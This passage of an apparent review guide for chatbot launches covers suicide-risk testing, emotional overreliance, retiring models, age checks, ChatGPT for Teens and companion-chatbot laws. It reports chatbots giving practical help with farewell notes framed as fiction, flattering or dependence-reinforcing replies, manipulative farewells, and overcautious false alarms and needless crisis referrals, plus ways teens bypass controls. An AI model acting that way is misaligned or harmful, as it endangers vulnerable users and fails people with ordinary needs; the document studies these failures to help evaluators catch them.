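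The researchers also found that clinicians could not reliably label safety turn by turn, which favours scoring whole conversations. Yet *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that of two conversations with nearly the same overall level of bad behaviour, one can begin badly and recover while the other gets steadily worse. A team can use the overall score to decide whether a model passes and have clinicians read a sample of conversations in full to see how the failures develop.

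### When a request could be fiction

Many people write about suicide for ordinary reasons. A novelist may need a farewell letter for a character, and a grieving sister may write a poem about her brother. The same request can also come from someone preparing for their own death.

Transluce found that recent models still helped with creative writing even when details suggested that the story was about the user. The few remaining cases of practical help with preparing for death were often similar, such as drafting farewell notes to family. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting this and that "they'll still help with the task".

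Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes similar findings from the company Mpathic, whose 50 clinicians designed 300 suicide-related role plays lasting 10 to 15 turns. Models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. Mpathic also tested signs of eating disorders that users presented as dieting, discipline or fitness.

A team can write each test request for a fictional suicide note in two versions. In the first, the user explains the plot of a novel, and the character's life is quite unlike theirs. In the second, the character shares the user's job, children and recent divorce, which the user mentioned twenty messages earlier. The chatbot should help with the first, since refusing all such fiction would turn away many writers. In the second, it should put the story aside, ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, and avoid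 writing a note they could use. The team should count errors on both versions, because a model that treats every request alike can still pass half the test.

### The benefits, and the harm of a cold reply

Many people say that chatbots help them. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) cites a RAND study in which 13.1 percent of young people had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 92.7 percent of those users found it somewhat or very helpful. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some companion users credited their chatbot with reducing loneliness or suicidal thoughts, although another study linked companion use to lower wellbeing. Crisis Text Line, a US crisis service, told TIME that people had contacted it after learning about it from a chatbot.

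People's reports that a chatbot helped them are weaker evidence than actual improvement, especially since people tend to rate sycophantic advice highly. But reviewers should take these reports seriously when deciding how cautious a chatbot should be. Someone who confides in a chatbot late at night and receives only a phone number may feel rejected and stop sharing anything.

A team can test for this with conversations about grief, exam stress, break-ups and dark humour, where the right response is usually to listen. Suppose an update raises the share of crises the chatbot recognises from 90 to 95 percent, but also raises false alarms in ordinary sad conversations from 1 to 6 percent. If 1,000 users are in crisis and 100,000 are sad but not in crisis, the chatbot would recognise 50 more crises and wrongly treat 5,000 more people as if they were in crisis. The update might still be worthwhile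 if the chatbot responds to a false alarm with one gentle question, but if it ends the conversation, the team should probably redesign that response before launch.

Clinicians often disagree about the best reply. When OpenAI asked them to rate answers on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. A difference of one or two points between models may depend on who did the grading. Several clinicians should rate the hardest cases, and the review should look at the replies where they disagree.

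### When does reliance become overreliance?

Nguyen and colleagues define emotional reliance as the extent to which someone turns to an AI for emotional support and regulation. They don't consider this harmful in itself, but they call it overreliance when it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the person's autonomy. The person may find it hard to stop, leave important judgements to the chatbot, or increasingly put it ahead of other people.

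They also distinguish overreliance from relational harm, meaning the bad effects the relationship can have. This helps a reviewer because the two don't always occur together. Someone might find it hard to end a chat every night but keep their friends and job, and someone who rarely uses a companion app might still be badly hurt by something it tells them.

To measure both, five annotators read 114 conversations from 110 of the adults, leaving out pure role-play. They found at least one behaviour relevant to overreliance in 63.2 percent of the conversations, but in only 9.8 percent of users' turns. They found visible harm in 10.5 percent of the conversations.

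That is 72 conversations with a warning behaviour and 12 with visible harm. If a company raised an alarm for each of the 72, at least 60 alarms would be for conversations with no visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue that interventions should respond to patterns that recur and compound, and should become stronger as the signs accumulate.

For example, a company might choose not to intervene when a user writes "you're the only one who gets me" after a bad day. If the user repeats this for weeks, the chatbot could ask about their friends and encourage the user to contact them. If the user also reports losing sleep and dropping out of classes, the company could suggest professional support and stop sending notifications that invite them back.

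Such a system needs to detect the behaviours automatically, and recent open models detected 12 of the 14 satisfactorily in at least one set-up. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the results may not generalise for behaviours they saw in only a few users. The donors were also adults who chose to share their chats, and harm that users never mentioned would not appear in them. The percentages are therefore not a good estimate of how common overreliance is, but a team could use the method to compare two versions of its own product.

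The test should also cover the chatbot's replies, because a long run of warm replies that accept a lonely person's withdrawal from friends may reinforce it. OpenAI trains its models to respond to signs of reliance by encouraging contact with other people. A reviewer can check whether a candidate model still does this after weeks of simulated conversations, when the suggestion has begun to annoy the user. The OpenAI and MIT trial could not establish that heavy use causes dependence, so usage time alone is not a good trigger for intervention.

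### Retiring a model that people love

Withdrawing a chatbot can be difficult after people have become attached to it, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days after many protested. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which could mean 800,000 people given ChatGPT's 800 million users.

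Those people had kept choosing an old model when newer ones were available, so they probably included many of the most attached users. A low usage figure can make retiring a model look easy even when much of the remaining use comes from the people its retirement will hurt.

Nguyen and colleagues cite the earlier closure of the companion app Soulmate, which users described as the loss of a relationship. Some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. The protests over GPT-4o show that a company can't treat every withdrawal of a model or app as a technical change, though they don't show how many people suffered in this way. Some users simply preferred GPT-4o's writing.

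Withdrawing a model also becomes harder on users over time. OpenAI rolled back HH, its flattering April 2025 update, within days, before many people could have grown used to it. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 21 months when OpenAI retired it. This is a reason to catch a model that encourages attachment at its first launch review, when rejecting it does users little harm.

Users' attachment should not be a reason to keep a harmful model indefinitely, because the people most distressed by losing it may include those it has harmed most. A company that expects to retire a product can first stop offering it to new users so that they don't become attached. It can then give existing users several weeks' notice and a way to save their conversations, and schedule extra support staff around the closing date. A dangerous fault may leave no time for this, so the team should write the message to users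 and plan the support before launch.

### Who reads the flagged conversations?

A detector does little good if nobody acts on what it finds. The Raine family alleges that 377 messages were flagged and nobody acted on them. Before launch, a company has to decide which flags trigger an automatic response, which go to a person, and what that person may do.

ChatGPT has too many users for people to read every conversation. If 1.5 million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning and each case took five minutes to read, reading those cases alone would take 125,000 hours a week. If each employee read for 30 hours a week, OpenAI would need more than 4,000 people, not counting the time spent on false alarms. Large companies therefore need software to respond at once and to pick out the most urgent cases for human review.

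A smaller company could read every flagged conversation but would still need to plan for busy hours. Suppose it has a million weekly users and 1,500 flagged conversations a week, or about nine an hour. One reviewer who reads 12 an hour could handle that average rate but would fall behind at busy times. If 18 arrive every hour for five hours on a Sunday night, 30 will be waiting at the end, and the last will wait two and a half hours. Keeping one reviewer on duty day and night would take about six employees.

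Launch reviewers should therefore set a maximum waiting time and use a simulated surge to test whether the team can meet it. An update can overload the team without making the chatbot less safe, for example by adding users or making the detector more sensitive. If the team can't handle the expected number of flags, the company can launch to fewer people until it hires more staff.

The person reading also needs something useful to do. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that can alert someone the user has chosen, such as a friend or relative, if the system detects a serious safety risk. The user has to set it up in advance, but ChatGPT had never notified NPR's reporter, the reporter's editor or several other users about the feature, and a producer who was new to ChatGPT saw no mention of it when she signed up. When she asked ChatGPT about it, it first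 suggested that she might be thinking of another app. The feature also didn't work in voice conversations.

OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert, said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. A reviewer should ask what share of users have turned a safeguard on, because it does little good if almost nobody has found it. They should also ask what happens to users who have listed no contact, since they may be the most isolated.

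### Questions for the reviewer

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How many people in crisis will use this product? | An estimate from real traffic, with the detector's error rates and clinicians' checks of a sample |
| Do safeguards weaken in long conversations? | Failure rates per reply at several depths, including conversations with more than 100 turns |
| Does the finished app behave like the model we tested? | The same conversations through the API and the app, in text and voice |
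| Which failures became more common? | Separate counts for each type of failure and condition, on the old and new versions |
| Does the model offer help and harm in the same reply? | A count of replies that contain harmful material, whatever else they contain |
| Can it recognise a personal crisis presented as fiction? | Paired requests, with errors counted in both directions |
| Does it turn away people who only want to talk? | False-alarm rates for grief, stress and dark humour, with clinicians' ratings of warmth |
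| Does it encourage overreliance? | Simulated relationships lasting weeks, scored for patterns across conversations |
| Who reads flagged conversations, and how quickly? | Staffing for every hour of the week, waiting times in a simulated surge, and a named person in charge |
| What can that person do? | A written procedure for urgent cases, including users who have no trusted contact |
| How would we withdraw this from people who are attached to it? | A retirement plan with notice, saved conversations and extra support, and a shorter version for emergencies |

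## What should a review ask about children and teenagers?

OpenAI requires ChatGPT users to be at least 13, but younger children use chatbots too. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a 2026 assessment by a US nonprofit that rates digital products for families, cites a survey in which 67 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot. They named ChatGPT more often than any other chatbot. Reviewers should plan for children using the product even if the terms of use exclude them.

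Duffy (2025), in *Nearly a third of American teens interact with AI chatbots daily*, reported on a Pew Research Center survey of nearly 1,500 US teenagers. Among those aged 13 and 14, 57 percent had used a chatbot, compared with 68 percent of those aged 15 to 17. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) found that 46 percent of teenagers in Brazil used chatbots daily, compared with 20 percent in France. Learning and looking things up were by far the most common uses.

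The youngest users may need the most protection. KPUG, a US radio station, cites research in which 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice. A company that counts children only by their declared age will miss those who lied about it and are using the product with adult settings.

### Three ways to establish age

A company can ask users their age (age declaration), use software to estimate it from their behaviour (age prediction), or check evidence such as an identity document or have a contractor check it (age verification). Each method can class a minor as an adult or an adult as a minor.

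| Method | How a minor might pass as an adult | How an adult might be classed as a minor |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A 12-year-old enters an earlier year of birth | An adult mistypes the date or uses a child's account |
| Prediction | A 16-year-old mostly asks about a part-time job and cars | A teacher asks about middle-school homework every afternoon |
| Verification | A teenager borrows an older sibling's document | An adult has no accepted document or refuses to share one |

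OpenAI uses all three. It announced its plan to predict users' ages in *Building towards age prediction* (2025). According to a Korean news report by 박, *챗GPT, 하루 메시지 6배↑…이달 말 미성년자 전용 출시*, ChatGPT would apply the under-18 settings when the system was unsure. The system considers the user's stated age, how old the account is, when the person uses ChatGPT and what they discuss. Adults placed in the teen settings by mistake can verify their age to leave them.

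This arrangement is much better at correcting the error of treating adults as minors than the error of treating minors as adults. An adult who loses features will complain and prove their age, but a 14-year-old with adult settings has little reason to report the mistake. If the company adjusts its system in response to complaints, it will tend to let more minors through. Reviewers should therefore set a limit on missed minors before launch and measure that error separately.

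Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's age prediction with accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age but never moved the accounts to the teen settings. A parent who saw such a reply could easily assume that the teen protections were on.

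The test used new accounts and invented users, so it does not show how often age prediction fails for real teenagers, who leave longer records. But a company shouldn't need weeks of behavioural evidence when a user says they are 13. It could apply the teen settings immediately and let adults who were joking or writing fiction verify their age.

In late October 2026, OpenAI announced that its system would consider more behavioural signals, according to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT*, an Italian news report. Other companies also have trouble identifying users under 18. In January of that year, Common Sense Media (2026) criticised xAI's chatbot Grok for failing to do so.

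### ChatGPT's delayed adult mode

Mistakes about age matter more when a feature is unsuitable for minors. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. Thubron wrote in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI had planned to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that it would produce text but no explicit images, audio or video.

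OpenAI briefed its advisory council on wellbeing and AI in January 2026. The members unanimously opposed the plan but could not block it. They argued that AI erotica could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

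According to the same report, OpenAI's age-prediction system classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so at that rate about 12 million minors would have adult access.

A company can lower this error by making the system more cautious, but the system will then class more adults as minors. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users under 18 and 9 million adults. Only the 12 percent in this example comes from the reports.

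| | Misses 12% of minors, flags 5% of adults | Misses 4% of minors, flags 15% of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Minors with adult access | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| Adults with teen settings | 450,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Share of accounts with teen settings that belong to adults | 34 percent | 58 percent |

The cautious version protects 80,000 more minors and inconveniences 900,000 more adults. That may be worthwhile for erotica, where most of those adults lose an optional feature, but may not be for a setting that blocks ordinary medical information. Reviewers should therefore set a separate limit for each feature.

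They should also ask which age check controls access. Altman had promised erotica for *verified* adults, but the 12 percent error rate was for predicting age. If all 120,000 misclassified minors tried to enter and a document check stopped 95 percent of them, 6,000 would still get through. That would be a big improvement, but only if the company requires everyone who wants the feature to pass the check, including people its system already classifies as adults.

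OpenAI postponed the mode in early March 2026, saying it had higher priorities. Later that month it put the mode on hold indefinitely and said it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported objections from staff and from investors, who saw little commercial benefit for the risk. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date.

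OpenAI has said what research it wants but not what result would justify a launch. If it resumes the project, reviewers will need the current system's measured error rate for minors and evidence about dependence among adults.

### Meta's rules for chatbots talking to children

In August 2025 Reuters disclosed an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The document permitted the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

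Approvals from several departments are rarely independent checks. If they were, and each of three departments had an even chance of catching a bad rule, only one bad rule in eight would pass all three. In practice, lawyers may ask whether a rule is lawful and engineers whether the software can apply it, while both assume that somebody else has considered the child. They may also know what their chief executive wants. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite reporting that Mark Zuckerberg largely ignored staff who objected to giving minors access to chatbots capable of romantic role-play. If so, another department's approval would have added little assurance.

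The accounts do not include what Meta asked each department to judge, so it is hard to know why the rule passed. The rule was written in plain language, so the reviewers did not need a better test to find it. A company can make such a rule harder to approve by attaching sample conversations, with the child's age at the top of each one. It can also make one person responsible for children's interests and let that person block the launch.

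Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, writing for a privacy group critical of Meta, say the company changed the rules only after news organisations reported on them. In December 2025 Duffy reported that Meta had updated its policies and planned in 2026 to let parents block teenagers from chatting with AI characters on Instagram. Such a control works only if parents find it and use it, so it can't replace a safe default.

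Changing the written rules also fixes only part of the problem, because the chatbot has to follow them. In a separate assessment, Common Sense Media found that Meta AI regularly missed clear signs of self-harm when teenagers were in crisis.

### ChatGPT for Teens: the promises and the tests

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, for users aged 13 to 17. It runs inside the regular ChatGPT app and consists of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features that switch on for accounts OpenAI believes belong to teenagers.

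Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts between 25 August and 28 September. It sent more than 4,000 prompts in all. The table compares the results with the promises in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) and the launch details in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

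| Safeguard | What OpenAI promised | What testers found after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis support | Stronger protections in areas such as self-harm and eating disorders | ChatGPT offered a hotline, professional or medical resource in 74 percent of the cases that needed one |
| Parental alerts | Notifications to linked parents in "limited high-risk situations" | More than a dozen newly linked accounts produced none in conversations of up to an hour |
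| Break reminders | A reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours | Two reminders appeared across nearly 2,000 prompts |
| Limits on friend-like language | No romantic language, encouragement of dependence or suggestion of feelings | ChatGPT refused romance but still described preferences and a continuing friendship |
| Study Hours | Tutoring mode on by default at chosen times | Deleting "@study" from a message turned it off |
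| Quiet Hours | No access at chosen times | The block worked unless the teenager changed the device's time zone |

In the tests, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. Clinicians judged much of its advice sound. Common Sense Media still rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests showed that the safeguards worked.

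Banning teenagers from ChatGPT could also harm them. Some would move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, and others would claim to be 19 when opening an account and lose the teen protections. A ban would therefore protect many minors only if OpenAI had a better way of recognising them.

### Crisis replies before and after the launch

Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts required a crisis resource. After the launch, ChatGPT more often told teenagers to involve a trusted adult, but referred them to outside help less often.

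| Share of the 201 replies that included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77 to 74 percent is about six replies and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is about 20 replies, which is less likely to be chance. The hotline rate fell from 63 to 3 percent on depression prompts and from 88 to 77 percent on suicide and self-harm prompts, but rose from 4 to 58 percent on substance use prompts.

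As the researchers acknowledged, the tests cannshow that the teen settings caused the decline, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. But families use the model and the settings together, so the decline matters whichever one caused it. OpenAI could separate their effects by running the same prompts on one model with the teen settings on and off.

Replies also became about half as long, which can help someone in distress, but they were harder to read. On the matched prompts, the reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. Before the launch, almost every reply to a serious prompt included a question, usually a safety check such as whether the user felt faint. Afterwards, only 13 percent did. A team that shortens replies should check what has been left out.

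ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none of them needed one. Teenagers who see many unnecessary referrals may learn to ignore the necessary ones.

In one failure caused by product testing, ChatGPT prompted a user to choose between two replies during a conversation about hearing voices after four days without sleep. In another conversation, about disordered eating, it displayed a request for an App Store rating. A launch team can suppress such requests when its classifiers detect a possible crisis, and exclude those conversations from preference tests.

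### The dispute over parental alerts

OpenAI disputes the assessment mainly over the alerts. It told Marketplace that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete" (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). Accounts had to be linked for about three hours before alerts could work. OpenAI also suggested that a technical problem might have delayed messages, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

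The testers replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* adds that the testers had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully launched. OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help page only after reviewing the findings.

How much the lack of alerts shows depends on how many accounts had been linked long enough, which Common Sense Media did not state. If half of such conversations normally triggered an alert, five properly linked accounts would all produce no alert only about 3 percent of the time. A single account would produce no alert half the time, so that result would mean little. A shared technical fault could also have blocked alerts from several accounts at once.

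The testers did receive four alerts during the longer tests. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on those subjects. All four concerned accounts that had discussed sensitive subjects for weeks, so the testers inferred that alerts depend on accumulated history. But these accounts had probably also been linked for longer, which also fits OpenAI's explanation.

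To settle this, testers could link 20 new accounts to parents and wait a day. For the next week, they would discuss only homework on ten accounts and sensitive subjects on the other ten. They would then make the same explicit disclosure on all 20. If only the second group produced alerts, the accounts' history would be the likely reason. If both groups did, the linking delay would be the better explanation for the original result.

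Safe on Social's *What ChatGPT for Teens Should Teach Us This Digital Citizenship Week* (2026), a press release critical of OpenAI, argues that if the controls weren't working for testers, they weren't working for families either. This is a fair criticism of the first few hours after accounts are linked, because a parent may link them out of worry that same evening. A short delay would matter much less to a family that linked its accounts months ago, provided the app told them when the alerts were active.

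Eating-disorder alerts were a clearer failure of launch planning. OpenAI announced them on 18 August, but they didn't start working until 10 September. For more than three weeks, a parent who had read the announcement could have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong.

OpenAI's head of youth and families told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before notifying a parent, and that the company aims to do this within an hour. Review can prevent false alarms and may help when contacting a parent would endanger the child. One of the invented teenagers in the tests, for example, lived with an abusive father. But review also takes time, so launch reviewers should measure how long an alert takes to reach the parent's phone after the teenager's message, including on nights and weekends.

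### Break reminders and friend-like replies

The three-hour wait does not explain the other findings, because the testers based those on ChatGPT's replies and on-screen features. OpenAI has said more generally that the assessment does not reflect how its safeguards work in practice.

Both break reminders appeared in single chats of more than 150 messages. Testers who sent nearly 400 prompts over three hours, split across different chats, saw none. The reminders therefore seemed to depend on the length of a single chat rather than time spent in the app. A teenager who starts a new chat for every subject might never see one.

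OpenAI published its first figures on teenage use on the same day as the assessment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reported that fewer than 2 percent of teenage users used ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared, the user paused or left within five minutes.

This fits the testers' results if reminders work but rarely appear. It is weak evidence that they work, because many people would have stopped within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could test whether reminders work by randomly delaying some of them by ten minutes and comparing when people stop.

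Still, if the 2 percent figure applied to the 100 million weekly users under 18, it could include up to 2 million teenagers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), a Greek report on the same figures, adds that over 80 percent of those with such long sessions had made at least one request related to learning, though a single algebra question in three hours would meet that threshold.

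ChatGPT's friend-like language changed little after the launch. One tester told ChatGPT that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it. ChatGPT validated the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me". It declined a romantic relationship with another user, then offered to keep chatting in a friendly way. It reliably suggested a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, but rarely when the concern was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

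Some of the examples are debatable. Common Sense Media counted phrases such as "I'm glad you told me" as implying feelings, but removing all such warmth could make it harder for a teenager to confide. The remark about not having to stop is more serious because, as a reply to a warning from friends, it makes continued use easier. Clinicians and teenagers could rate such replies separately for warmth and for encouraging dependence.

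Settings can increase the risk. Torney and Radesky pointed out on launch day, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, that teenagers could make ChatGPT's style friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. Their institute's later assessment did not test those options. A launch team should run its tests at the warmest setting as well as the default.

The Associated Press' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) noted that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies. That is a reason to examine its methods, although here it published findings unfavorable to a funder. It did not calculate how often its raters agreed, and it tested only in the United States. OpenAI could resolve more of the dispute by publishing how long alerts take, how many are missed and what share of teenagers have linked accounts.

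### Removing a feature instead of filtering it

By December 2025, Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s hold back-and-forth conversations with the invented characters on its app. The company had faced lawsuits from families, including one by the mother of Sewell Setzer III.

A filter blocks particular messages, such as sexual ones, but a teenager can become dependent on a character through months of individually harmless messages. If the relationship is the danger, removing open-ended chat addresses it more directly than filtering does. Reviewers can also easily check the removal by confirming that a teenager's account has no way to start such a chat.

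Removing the characters has drawbacks too. Teenagers who used them for creative writing or companionship lose them, and some may already be attached. Removal also depends on knowing who is a minor, because any teenager classed as an adult would keep the feature, probably without the filters meant for their age.

A company can avoid having to tell minors from adults by removing a feature for everyone. Duffy reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, had said the company's Copilot chatbot would never allow romantic or sexual conversations, even for adults. This takes a choice away from adults, but it means that a minor mistaken for an adult can't use the feature either. Reviewers should consider this option when a feature is dangerous to children and has little value to adults.

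### Questions for the reviewer

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How many minors will use this, including children below the minimum age? | Independent surveys for each launch country, compared with declared and predicted ages |
| How often does the age check fail in each direction? | Error rates for minors and adults, from people whose ages the team has confirmed |
| What happens when a user says they are 13? | Tests on accounts registered to adults, with the time until protections start |
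| Which age check controls each adult feature? | Attempts to enter through every route, including accounts predicted to be adult |
| Who has approved the rules for talking to children, and what did they approve? | Signed sample conversations with the child's age shown, and a named person who can block the launch |
| Did we test each safeguard from a new account, as a family would meet it? | Recorded tests on ordinary phones, from sign-up and account linking to the first alert |
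| How long does an alert take, and how many do we miss? | Times from message to parent, for accounts with and without a sensitive history |
| What protects a teenager whose parents never link an account? | The share of unlinked accounts, and crisis tests on those accounts |
| Did crisis replies get worse for any condition? | The same prompts before and after the change, with separate counts for hotlines, professionals and safety questions |
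| Can a 13-year-old understand the reply? | Reading-level scores and comprehension tests with young teenagers |
| Can a teenager easily get around the controls? | Attempts with new chats, deleted prefixes, changed time zones and false ages |
| Is every advertised safeguard working today? | A live check of each claim in the announcement before the company publishes it |
| Would removing the feature be safer than filtering it? | A comparison of harms, lost benefits and age-check errors for both options |

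## Which of these checks does the law already require?

Several laws now require companies to prepare for suicidal users, tell people that they are talking to software, and limit what chatbots offer children. China also requires a safety assessment for companion services and bans making dependence a goal. The EU, California and New York rules below barely address engagement targets or flattery.

| Rule | Products covered | Before release | After release | Who enforces it |
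|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation and exploitation | Any AI system sold or used in the EU | No set test, but a company may not release a system that breaks the ban | The ban still applies | National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | The most capable general-purpose models, from companies that signed | Assess harmful manipulation and other severe risks, and report to the AI Office | Monitor the model and report serious incidents | AI Office |
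| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots available in California | Have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and publish its details | Refer users in crisis, remind known minors to take breaks, and report yearly from July 2027 | Injured users, through civil lawsuits |
| New York's companion law | AI companions available in New York | Have a protocol for suicidal users | Remind all users every three hours that they are not talking to a person | State attorney general |
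| China's rules on human-like AI | Public services that offer sustained emotional interaction | Assess safety and file a report | Warn dependent users, remind everyone every two hours, and intervene in crises | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies |

### The EU's "significant harm" condition

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company need not have intended the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

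The harm condition excludes much of what a launch review should catch. The "one more thing" farewell that De Freitas and colleagues tested is manipulative, but delaying a user by a minute or two is hardly significant harm. If the same message keeps a depressed user awake every night for months, the harm may well be significant, and the Act's preamble recognises that harm can build up over time. But an A/B test would show only a series of short delays, so reviewers should test for the tactic itself.

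The first ban may not cover sycophancy, because it is unclear whether flattery that a model learned from user ratings is "purposefully" manipulative. The second ban protects children, and may protect people whose mental illness counts as a disability, but it does not list loneliness.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to a launch gate. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they meet the Act's binding duties for the most capable models. Signatories must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, before they put such a model on the market. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework but signed the code a few months later, so it still has to assess manipulation risk for models it releases in Europe.

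The code covers manipulation that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. That would include a covert election campaign run through chatbots, but probably not a bank's chatbot that falsely told customers an offer ended that night. Signatories also set their own limits on acceptable risk, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same result.

### California and New York

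The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the enacted text of SB 243, covers AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, adding memory to a friendly assistant could bring it under the law. Lawyers should therefore review a memory launch even if the company doesn't call its product a companion.

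One duty in SB 243 works as a launch gate. A company must not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. But the law sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require testing long conversations. If a protocol worked on the third message but failed on the hundredth, the courts would have to decide whether the company had complied.

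If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The knowledge requirement weakens these duties, because a company that makes little effort to establish users' ages may know of few minors.

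From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The figure will be hard to interpret, because a rise from 10,000 to 20,000 could mean more users in distress, a better detector or more false alarms. Companies must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, which may help, but they do not have to publish error rates.

The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, described the bill's aim as addressing the "emotional manipulation risks" of companion chatbots. Yet the duties in the final law concern disclosure, suicide and minors. A company could comply even if an adult spent ten hours a day with a chatbot that praised every decision.

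New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a suicide protocol. Its three-hour reminders cover adults as well as children, and the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared the two state laws with a draft of China's rules. She argues that US law leaves the relationship to the user's choice and intervenes only at extremes such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to shape product design. Her account of US law fits California's treatment of adults well, though the state's rules for minors go somewhat further.

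### China's assessment and its rules on dependence

China's interim rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Customer service, study tools and work assistants are exempt only if they don't provide such interaction.

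A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a service, adds a related feature, or uses new technology that significantly changes the service. It must do so again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) interprets the first duty as applying before launch. The translated text uses only the word "when", but app stores must check the assessment and refuse to list apps that break the rules, so in practice a provider needs to complete it before launching an app.

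China requires the provider to assess the product and file a report, but the provider can launch without waiting for approval. Provincial regulators review the reports once a year and can order a new assessment if a provider has not done one properly. The assessment must cover training data, crisis detection, complaints, protections for minors and older people, and how long people use the service, but the rules set no pass marks.

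Several articles deal directly with dependence:

- **Service goals.** Providers may not aim to replace people's social contact, control their psychology or make them dependent.
- **Warnings.** If a provider finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence, it must remind them prominently that the replies come from an AI.
- **Time reminders.** Everyone must get a reminder for every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' summary applies this only to dependent users, but the full text does not.
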